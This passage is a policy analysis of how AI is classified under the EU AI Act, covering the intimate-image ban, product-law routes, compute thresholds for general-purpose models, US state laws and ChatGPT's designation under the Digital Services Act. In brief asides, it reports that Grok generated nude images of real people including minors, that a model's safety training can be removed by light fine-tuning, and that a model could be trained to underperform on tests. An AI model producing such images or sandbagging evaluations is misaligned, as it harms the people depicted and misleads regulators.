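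The Parliament and the Council can each block a delegated act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

The limit to existing areas could make new kinds of product hard to add to the list. For example, the Commission would struggle to add companion chatbots, even with good evidence that they harm teenagers, because none of the eight areas clearly covers them. The Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act. They would also have to amend it to ban another practice, because the Commission cannot change the list of prohibitions by delegated act.

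### Moving intimate images to the prohibited tier

The Parliament and the Council used this power in 2026 to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Annex III does not mention image generators, so they had generally faced only transparency duties, such as marking their output as AI-generated. The ban moved some of them directly from the transparency tier to the prohibited tier.

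The change followed a scandal over Grok, the AI assistant on the social media platform X. Early in 2026, users were able to generate thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament and its rapporteur for the 2026 amendments, led the push for the ban, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*.

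Legislators did not rely on stated purpose alone. Under the text adopted by the European Parliament and Council, a company may not sell a system intended to generate such material. It also may not sell a system if all of the following are true:

- The system's design or capabilities make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome.
- Users can get it without significant technical modification.
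- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

A general image generator could therefore be illegal even if its terms of service forbid nude images of real people. The company can make it legal by adding safeguards, such as training the model to refuse such requests or filtering its output. These safeguards do not have to be perfect, but they should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

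BSA could also cite the ban in its argument about paragraph 12. Legislators explicitly included foreseeability in the ban but made the high-risk list depend on intended purpose, so one could infer that they did not want foreseeable uses to count under Annex III. The Commission could reply that it is still looking at purpose, and that a company that advertises a system for every use has stated a very broad purpose.

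The ban applies to organisations and people who use AI systems professionally only if their purpose is to create the forbidden material. An advertising agency that uses a poorly protected image generator for ordinary product pictures does not break the rule, although the company that sold the generator may have.

The ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people. It excludes partially nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts, so it apparently does not cover an app that puts a colleague in a swimsuit. The Act also allows edits to an existing intimate picture if they do not expose more of the person or change the nature of any sexual activity shown. Other laws, such as privacy laws, may still apply.

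The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), a year before the high-risk duties for listed uses begin. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

Enforcement may be slower in some countries. A week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it, The Brussels Times reported. If they are right, victims there may have trouble finding a national authority that can act on a complaint under the Act.

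## Classification by product type: machinery, medical devices and the EU AI Act

Article 6(1), the AI Act's other route into the high-risk category, covers AI in products that EU law already regulates. A system is high-risk under this route if it meets both of these conditions:

- It is a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or it is such a product itself.
- That product requires a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it before sale.

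Annex I lists laws rather than individual products. These laws cover toys, lifts, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft, among other things. The European Commission points out in its draft guidelines that the AI Act relies on these laws to determine how risky a product is. Legislators can therefore change which AI systems are high-risk by amending a law on toys or medical devices, without changing the AI Act.

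### Applying the two conditions

Medical software is the clearest example of AI that is itself a product. A program that looks for tumours in breast scans is a medical device in its own right, so it doesn't matter whether it is also a safety component. In most other industries the AI is part of something larger, such as a camera system that stops an industrial robot when a person comes too close. AI that isn't in the product when it leaves the factory, such as a software update, an add-on or a remote service, can also be high-risk.

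The condition about outside assessment is more complicated because EU product laws offer manufacturers several standard procedures, called modules. Under module A, which suits simple, low-risk products, the manufacturer checks its own product. Most of the others require a notified body to examine the design, the production or both.

Some laws let a manufacturer use module A for a riskier product if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the safety requirements. The Commission says AI in such a product can still be high-risk, because manufacturers should not be able to choose their risk category by choosing a procedure. Legislators took the same position in the preamble to the EU's 2025 toy safety law. The AI in a toy can therefore be high-risk because toys of that kind normally require outside assessment, even if the manufacturer uses module A and no outside body examines the toy.

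The European Union tried to clarify this in its 2026 amendments, but the new Article 43(3) seems to support two conflicting readings. A manufacturer may skip assessment by a notified body only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's common specifications, covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Under the same paragraph, however, manufacturers need not choose assessment by a notified body just because their product contains high-risk AI. Until the AI standards are finished, a toymaker can't apply them, and it could reasonably conclude either that it needs a notified body or that it doesn't.

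Under another amendment, products no longer meet the condition if they need outside assessment only because they might interfere with radio signals, which is unrelated to safety. This should keep the AI in many connected household gadgets out of the high-risk category.

### What Sections A and B switch on

Annex I has two sections, and the AI Act treats them very differently.

| | Section A | Section B |
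|---|---|---|
| Examples | Toys, lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances, medical devices | Cars, aircraft, trains and, since July 2026, machinery |
| Can the AI be high-risk under Article 6(1)? | Yes | Yes |
| Requirements on training data, logging, human oversight and so on | Apply directly from August 2028 | Apply only through rules made under the product law |
| Who sets the detailed AI rules | Mainly the AI Act and its standards | Mainly the Commission, under each product law |

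Moving a law from Section A to Section B therefore leaves the AI in the high-risk category, but only a few articles of the AI Act still apply to it. One lets member states allow tests in real-world conditions, and several others amend the product laws so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules under those laws.

"Take into account" is a fairly weak instruction, and legislators can also forget to include it. In 2026 the European Union had to add it to seven more articles of its aviation law because the original AI Act had not covered all the relevant powers.

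Read literally, the list of articles that apply to Section B products also omits the AI Act's transparency duties. The Act might therefore not require a high-risk system that talks to people to disclose that it is a machine. Legislators may not have intended this, and a court could read the provision more narrowly.

### The 2026 fight over Section A

Section A originally listed twelve laws. During the negotiations on the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament voted to move all of them to Section B. The high-risk requirements would then no longer have applied directly under any product law. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, resisted the move.

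Parliament's approach appealed to manufacturers because a company that makes lifts, for example, already deals with lift law and with a notified body that knows lifts, and would rather handle its AI requirements the same way. But the Commission would have had to write AI requirements for a dozen kinds of product. Some sectors would probably have received theirs late, and the requirements might have differed between sectors for no good reason. A company that sells the same vision system to makers of toys, lifts and medical devices could have had more rules to follow.

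Talks on 28 April 2026 failed, but negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The Council gave its final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July. It moved machinery to Section B and left the other eleven laws, including the one on medical devices, in Section A.

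In the preamble, the European Union justified the exception by "the specific nature of machinery and the machinery sector" and the need to simplify the rules. This explains little, since lifts and medical devices also have a specific nature. A better reason might be that machinery already had more AI rules of its own than most of the other products. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment for certain safety components that use machine learning.

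### Safeguards for machinery

Legislators went further for machinery than the weak instruction that applies to aircraft. The Commission must adopt delegated acts that add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk duties begin for products in Section A. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must also provide a level of protection consistent with the Act.

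Until machinery has its own AI standards, a manufacturer that follows the standards written for the AI Act is also presumed to conform to the Machinery Regulation's AI requirements. For a robot maker, then, the practical difference from Section A may be small at first.

Some gaps remain. The European Union described the additions as "health and safety requirements", while the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. A system that stops a robot when it detects a person might work less well for people with darker skin. The new rules should cover this because it is a safety problem as well as a discriminatory one. They might not cover an employer who uses the same cameras to record how often each worker enters the robot's cell. Other laws restrict such recording, and it could be a listed use if the employer uses the records to judge performance.

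The list of things the delegated acts must reflect also omits the AI Act's duties for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. For products in Section A, an employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, but an employer that buys a machine with the same kind of AI may have no such duty under the AI Act. Laws on workplace safety and consultation could fill part of this gap, but they vary between countries.

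The delegated acts could also be late. The Commission missed its deadline for the guidelines on high-risk systems, and either the Parliament or the Council could block the acts. If they are late, machinery will no longer be subject to the AI Act's requirements but will not yet have its own.

### Limiting duplicate duties

A new Article 2(13) gives manufacturers in the other eleven sectors a more limited concession. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that limit particular AI Act duties where a product law already gives equivalent or better protection. It can do this for most duties on high-risk systems, from risk management to quality management, but only if the overall level of protection does not fall.

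This seems a better way to handle duplication than moving a whole law. The Commission has to compare the two laws duty by duty and say which systems benefit and on what conditions. For example, it might excuse device makers from some of the AI Act's rules on monitoring risks, because the MDR already requires them to monitor risks throughout a product's life. It would have more trouble excusing them from the rules on training data, because the MDR has no direct equivalent.

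It is hard to tell how much duplication there is. The European Union wrote in one part of the preamble that the AI Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them", but in another part it justified the new power by the need to minimise duplications. The laws probably overlap more in paperwork than in substance. The original Act already let companies include AI risk and quality management in the systems they run for other laws, and the Commission must now publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to do this.

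The amendments also make outside assessment easier to arrange. A notified body that already checks lifts or medical devices may also check the AI in them, if its existing authorisation covered certain points such as its independence. It must apply for a separate designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Where the product law provides for it, a single application can cover both laws.

### The old and new definitions of a safety component

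For AI that is part of a larger product, most disputes will be about what counts as a "safety component". The AI Act has its own definition, so a part can be a safety component under lift law but not under the AI Act, or the other way round.

Both the old and the new definition cover a component that has a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The 2026 amendments only added that the safety function depends on the component's intended purpose. In its May 2026 draft, the European Commission had already interpreted the old definition this way, in almost the same words. The addition mainly turned a non-binding interpretation into law.

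New paragraphs of Article 6 exclude AI that serves only purposes such as convenience or performance, and this exclusion may matter more. It does not apply if a failure would endanger health and safety, but legislators did not mention property there, although they did in the definition.

Suppose an AI system adjusts the pressure in an unstaffed industrial boiler to save fuel, and a fault could wreck the boiler but could not hurt anyone. The definition alone would make the system a safety component because its failure endangers property, but the new paragraphs apparently exclude it because its only purpose is performance and no person is at risk. If this reading is right, the amended high-risk category no longer covers AI that could cause only property damage, at least where the AI's purpose is efficiency.

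Narrowing the definition of "safety component" does not help the maker of stand-alone medical software, such as a program that reads scans, because Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a regulated product whether or not it is a safety component. It could help the maker of a ventilator whose AI only saves battery power, provided that a fault could not cut off the patient's air.

### Testing the definition on a lift

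Predictive maintenance is a good test of the new definition, because its purpose can be to save money, prevent accidents or both. Suppose a company sells software that reads the vibration, door and brake sensors in a new lift and predicts when parts will need replacing. Lifts are in Section A, and EU law requires a notified body for all new lifts, so the only open question is whether the software meets the definition of a safety component.

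If the company sells the software as a way to reduce breakdowns and repair bills, the software has no safety function, because recital 7 of the 2026 amendments excludes systems intended only for performance optimisation or service efficiency. But if the company adds to its brochure that the software finds worn brakes before they become dangerous, that claim could make the software high-risk, because the European Commission's draft lists detecting wear in safety-related parts as an example of a safety function.

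Deleting the sentence may not be enough, because the failure test doesn't depend on what the company intended. The Commission counts a missed warning as a possible malfunction, and it counts leaving a product in an unsafe state as endangering people. What matters is what happens when the software misses a worn brake:

- If technicians still inspect the brake on a fixed schedule, the lift is about as safe as it would be without the software. The company has a good argument that the software is not a safety component.
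- If technicians come only when the software calls them, the worn brake stays in use. The software is then probably a safety component, even if the brochure mentions only repair bills.

The company could reply that a lift has other equipment to stop a falling car. The draft gives this argument some support, since it requires the danger to be more than a theoretical possibility in the particular product. The argument would be convincing for software that monitors the display panel, but less so for software that monitors a brake. The Commission is fairly strict about lifts in general. For example, it says that AI controlling when the doors close may be a safety component even if its purpose is to run the lift efficiently, because a malfunction could injure someone.

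The company has to classify the software before it knows how each building's owner will use it, so the classification will depend heavily on the instructions it gives owners. If the company wants to keep the software out of the high-risk category, it should tell owners to keep their fixed inspections. That would also make the lifts safer, but it would make the software harder to advertise as a way to save money on inspections.

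### How a change to medical device law could shrink the high-risk category

Medical devices stayed in Section A in July 2026, but the Commission had already proposed a separate law that would move them. The proposal, published on 16 December 2025, would revise the MDR and the regulation on diagnostic tests such as blood tests. It would affect AI through a rule on how to classify software and through Annex I of the AI Act.

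The MDR sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It goes into Class IIb or III if a bad decision could cause serious harm or death. A notified body must check software in Class IIa and above, while the makers of Class I software generally check it themselves.

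The Commission proposed a milder Rule 11 that could put more software in Class I. Suppose a company sells an AI app that examines a photograph of a mild rash and suggests a cream, and suppose the new rule would put it in Class I:

1. Today the app is in Class IIa, because it provides information for a decision about treatment.
2. A notified body must therefore check it, so it meets both conditions of Article 6(1) and is a high-risk AI system.
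3. Under the new rule, the app moves to Class I and no longer needs a notified body.
4. Article 6(1) then no longer applies, and the app is not high-risk under that route.

The app, its users and the AI Act all stay the same. Cowlishaw, Koyuncu and Spivey, lawyers at Covington, noted this effect on the day the proposal came out. They wrote in *European Commission Announces (Long Awaited) Proposal to Simplify EU Medical Device Regulations* that the change could reduce the number of AI devices that count as high-risk.

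There is a reasonable case for a milder rule, because the current one puts almost any software that informs treatment in Class IIa or higher, even when it falls in the lowest category of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum's risk table. A small company that makes an app for skin rashes may have to pay for an outside assessment that finds few problems.

But the same decision would remove both the app's outside check under the MDR and the AI Act's requirements on training data, logging and human oversight. These protections deal with different problems. A simple app might not need a notified body's review, but if it was trained mostly on photographs of pale skin, it could still give bad advice to people with darker skin. Legislators could avoid this by applying some AI requirements to Class I software without requiring an outside assessment.

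A Class I device could still be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, such as triaging emergency patients. Most medical software has no use listed there.

### The proposal to move devices to Section B

The Commission's other change would move both medical device laws from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. It would apply to devices that still need a notified body. A program that diagnoses strokes would remain high-risk under Article 6(1), but the AI Act's rules on training data and human oversight would no longer apply directly to its maker. The German Medical Association pointed out in July 2026 that AI devices would be exempt from most of the Act, including its specific requirements for high-risk systems (Bundesärztekammer (2026)).

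Industry groups support the move. ZVEI, which represents German electrical and digital companies, wants the MDR to describe the whole conformity assessment for a device that uses AI. It expects this to prevent contradictions and double regulation, according to E-HEALTH-COM (2026). MedTech Europe, the trade association for medical technology companies, also favours a single set of rules under device law.

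Testing bodies have opposed weakening the AI Act's role. TIC Council, the international association of testing, inspection and certification companies, wants to keep independent assessment of AI in regulated products. Germany's TÜV-Verband, which represents the TÜV testing companies, warned on 3 December 2026 that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients.

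Both sides have money at stake, since manufacturers pay for the assessments that testing companies sell. The manufacturers' argument seems strongest where the two laws require similar documents, and the new Article 2(13) already gives the Commission a way to deal with that overlap. It is weaker for training data and bias, where moving the MDR to Section B would leave a gap until someone wrote new rules. The testing companies' argument is stronger against the milder Rule 11 than against the move, because the milder rule would end outside assessment of some software. A Class IIb device would still need a notified body after the move, though that body would have fewer AI requirements to check.

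Protection therefore depends largely on what replaces the AI Act's requirements. For machinery, legislators required the Commission to set AI requirements by a fixed date and listed the articles of the Act they must reflect. The device proposal gives the Commission powers to set AI requirements, and some member states want to add to them, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June. If the final law does not oblige the Commission to set these requirements by a certain date, medical AI would have a weaker safeguard than industrial robots.

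The Commission published an estimate of how much money the revision would save, but it did not carry out an impact assessment. It considered one unnecessary because the key features of the existing device laws would remain the same. Even if that is true, it is a poor reason not to assess the AI changes, which would remove requirements that have not yet begun to apply.

### Where Parliament and the Council stand

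Parliament's health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026. It kept most of the Commission's proposal but made some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband's complaint that day about exemptions from the AI Act addressed the committee's position, so the committee probably kept the move to Section B in some form. The full Parliament planned to vote in early 2027.

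The Council seems to have become more open to moving medical devices than it was in the spring. The Council of the EU reported that by June, several member states supported limiting how far the AI Act applies to devices, to avoid overlaps and create one framework. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 8 December. In a press release that day, *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband said the position would leave safety gaps by reducing independent checks and lowering safety requirements for AI.

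The shift may have happened because different people are handling the question. The revision is a health law, so health ministers discuss it in the Council and the health committee leads in Parliament, while the committee on the internal market and consumer protection only gives an opinion. People who work on medical devices may know best which AI duties are redundant, but they have less reason to worry about what happens to the AI Act if each sector leaves it in turn.

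Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text. If they agree before August 2028 and keep the move to Section B, makers of medical AI may never have to comply directly with the high-risk requirements that negotiators kept for them in May 2026.

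## Classification by size: general-purpose AI and its thresholds

Classification by purpose or product type works poorly for general-purpose models, because their developers can't foresee everything that other companies will build with them. If EU legislators had classified AI only in these ways, most duties would have fallen on those other companies.

The AI Act therefore gives the model's own provider separate duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, unless the model is free and open-source. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a smaller category, have extra duties and no open-source exemption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must test their models, including by attacking them to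 find weaknesses. They must also reduce risks at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the rules, though providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

Both categories depend mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train the model.

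### How compute stands in for danger

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), listing those tasks precisely isn't feasible, and companies need a condition that is simple to check. The guidelines therefore use training compute, which combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily.

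*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends the use of training compute as a measure of a model's potential danger. Its argument starts from scaling laws, which are observed relationships between a model's training compute and its prediction errors. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable. More capable models are likely to be used by more people, and they may do more harm if people misuse them or if they pursue goals that their developers didn't intend.

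Each of these steps holds only usually, not always, so the connection weakens with each one. A model trained mostly on novels might be less dangerous than expected from its compute, and a small model trained on virology data might be more dangerous.

### The arithmetic

A common estimate of training compute is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are pieces of text, often short words or parts of words. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

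| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Likely category in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | Not general-purpose |
| Large model, less data | 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose |
| Large model, more data | 100 billion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10²⁵ | General-purpose with systemic risk |

The small model is a worked example from the Commission's guidelines, which PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces. The others are hypothetical. A model with 100 billion parameters crosses the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations when trained on about 16.7 trillion tokens. Users would probably struggle to tell the two large models apart, but only one is subject to the extra duties.

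For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula should count only the parameters used for each token. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that its V3 model had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion of them for each token. It trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the threshold, although V3 competed with some of the best models of its time.

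### The lower threshold

In its guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. The Commission chose this figure because training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute.

The Commission had suggested 10²² in its consultation draft, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions. It raised the figure after deciding that some of its small example models were unrepresentative, because academics and non-profits had trained them only for research. The small model in the table would have been above the draft threshold but is below the final one. The Commission removed a range of models from the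 category by raising the exponent in a non-binding document.

The threshold is only indicative. A model that took 10²⁴ operations to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while a model below the threshold can still qualify if it competently does many different things. This exception for smaller models could become important as developers get better results from them, but a company would have to notice that its own model qualifies.

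### Notifying the Commission and contesting the category

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Legislators chose that figure to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

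Article 52 requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will do so. Providers plan their training runs in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before the main run starts. If the estimate is already above the threshold, they have to notify the Commission then. If it isn't, they must keep counting, because any later training by the same provider counts as part of the same model. The developer of the 15-trillion-token model above would have to notify the Commission if it decided to train the model on another two trillion tokens after release.

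A provider can use its notification to argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply evidence, such as benchmark results, that the model isn't among the most advanced. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe, because reducing the risk is one of the duties that come with the category. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it tells the provider, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

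The Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level of capability. As the best models improve, a provider whose model is just above 10²⁵ should find it easier to argue that the model is no longer one of them. This keeps the category small, but it doesn't fit well with the purpose of the rules. A model that could help someone make a pathogen doesn't become less dangerous when a competitor releases a better one. It might be reasonable to relax the rules if society has adapted, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, but a model can fall behind the frontier without that happening.

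The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the types of input and output, according to SpringLex's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models*. The criteria also include the model's reach among businesses and other users. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

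No company appears to have announced a successful rebuttal, and the Commission does not appear to have announced a designation based on these criteria. The Commission can also change the 10²⁵ threshold by delegated act, but seems not to have done so yet.

There is a case for setting the threshold relative to the largest training run. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. They found that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would instead capture about 14 to 16 new models a year. The Commission would receive far fewer notifications under a relative threshold, but models would also leave the category simply because someone else had trained a bigger one.

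### When a modifier becomes the provider

Many companies fine-tune existing models, training them further on data for their own purposes. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means training on more than five trillion additional tokens. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet this test.

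If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is a third of 10²⁵ if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't.

A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Act presumes that the modified one does too. The company must then notify the Commission and take on the extra duties.

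The rule spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's risk. Someone can remove a model's safety training with very little fine-tuning, using far less than a third of the original compute. The European Commission says a modifier should become the provider only after "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Removing the safeguards from a highly capable model could easily change its systemic risk significantly, so the Commission might need to look beyond its indicative figure in such a case.

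### What the measure misses

An experiment from early 2025 shows that a model can become much more capable with little additional training compute. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 difficult questions, along with step-by-step reasoning that a Google model had produced. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 advanced chips. The resulting model beat o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released a few months earlier, by up to 27% on competition mathematics.

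The fine-tuning took at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, assuming the chips ran at their theoretical maximum speed. Alibaba had trained the original model on up to 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The researchers therefore used less than 1/40,000 of the compute at which the Commission would treat them as the provider of a new model.

Part of this gain came from distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. If a company distils its own large general-purpose model into a smaller one, the smaller model still counts as general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Such a rule is harder to apply when a company distils a competitor's model, since it probably won't know how much compute the competitor used.

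The researchers also got better answers by making the model reason for longer. When it was about to stop, they added the word "Wait" to its reasoning, and its score on a difficult mathematics exam rose from 50% to 57%. The compute a model uses to answer questions is called inference compute. It doesn't count towards the threshold, and the developer can't know in advance how much of it users will buy.

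These results undermine the idea that two models with the same training compute are about equally capable. They don't prove that anyone can cheaply turn a harmless model into a dangerous one, because they concern mathematics and the original model was already strong.

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a regulator needs a number before the model is released, and usually before anyone can run benchmarks on it. A company could also train its model to do badly on a particular test. Even *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a lobbying paper on the draft guidelines, supported compute as an "imperfect quantitative proxy" for now. It argued that companies should have the option of a test based on capabilities, but acknowledged that benchmarks go out of date quickly and that there is no standard way to use them.

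This seems a good argument for using compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, but a weaker one for ignoring every model below the threshold. The provider of a large model that turns out to be harmless wastes some money on evaluations, whereas a small model that turns out to be dangerous may never have had to be checked. The Commission's power to designate smaller models is therefore important, though it only helps if someone notices them.

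### Adding revenue in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set a compute threshold ten times the EU's and also take the company's revenue into account.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Annual revenue | No test | Over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Over $500 million |
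| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | Usually 15 days | 72 hours |
| Start of main duties | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The 17-trillion-token model in the earlier table counts as having systemic risk in the EU but is far below the American threshold of 10²⁶. To reach that threshold, its developer would have to train it on about 167 trillion tokens or make the model ten times as large.

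In California, a company that trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer". It must report critical safety incidents and publish certain information when it releases the model. If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks.

Revenue is some indication of whether a company can afford compliance staff, but very little indication of whether its model is dangerous. A start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors, train an extremely capable model and still have almost no sales. California would then require less of it than of a profitable company with a safer model.

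The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. This made compliance easier for companies that operate in both states, but spending on compute was arguably the better test, since even a start-up with little revenue must spend heavily on compute to train a huge model.

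The EU's threshold is more flexible because it only creates a presumption. In California the figure is part of the definition, so a company can't leave the category by showing that its model is harmless. The state would also have to change the law to add a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services such as social networks and marketplaces, measures size by number of users. Online platforms and search engines get additional duties if they have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, and the Commission designates them as "very large".

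OpenAI reports user numbers for ChatGPT's search feature rather than for ChatGPT as a whole. The number rose from 11.2 million in October 2024 to 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. Euronews reported that by October 2025 OpenAI's figure was about 120 million and the Commission had begun an assessment. The Commission hoped to finish it in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026).

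The European Commission did not designate ChatGPT as a very large online search engine until 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By then, ChatGPT had 159.1 million declared users, more than Microsoft's Bing but less than half as many as Google Search, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page now gives 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026.

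ChatGPT's user numbers were far above the threshold, so the harder question was whether it is a search engine. The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because searching the web is one of the ways it can answer queries.

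The legal scholar Joan Barata had objected to this approach in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, arguing that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search. He wanted to distinguish tools that help people search from those that write elaborate answers, even if the answers are based on a search. The words "in any format" seem to favour the Commission, since a written answer with links is a format. But Barata's objection is convincing for conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web.

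Those conversations may fall outside the designation. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives the example of a local election. The DSA should cover a request to name the candidates, but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for, where misinformation could do at least as much damage.

OpenAI has to assess risks from its search service and "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function could be one of these systems. This seems reasonable, since the same model writes both search and chat answers and a user can move between them in a single conversation. The Commission has not decided whether the chat function is included.

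It could have called ChatGPT a platform instead. Stan points out that platform law protects companies from liability for content their users upload, so this label could have implied that ChatGPT's answers are someone else's content. The search engine label doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because the DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary too. A court may still have to decide who is responsible for the model's output.

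OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections, children and users' mental health. It must also pay for independent audits every year, publish a database of the advertisements it shows, and give approved researchers access to data. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual revenue.

These duties will start about 15 months after the end of the first six-month period in which ChatGPT search passed 45 million users. Unlike a compute threshold, which can apply before a model is released, a user threshold can only apply once a service is popular. The two tests also cover different companies. Anthropic reported that its services had well below 45 million EU users in the six months to October 2025, which kept them below the DSA threshold however capable its models were.

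Amazon and Zalando, an online fashion retailer, challenged their designations, but the EU's General Court dismissed both cases in 2025. OpenAI does not appear to have challenged its designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the designation may also make it easier for the Commission to regulate ChatGPT under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies. That law covers search engines but has no category for generative AI.

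## Medical device or ordinary software: the test applied by the US FDA

ChatGPT also answers medical questions, which in the United States raises the older issue of whether software that gives medical advice is a medical device. American law defines a device mainly by what its maker intends it for, regardless of training compute or user numbers, and Congress has excluded some software from the definition. Unlike the maker of ordinary software, the maker of a device may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it, and generally has to follow rules on quality control, labelling and reporting injuries.

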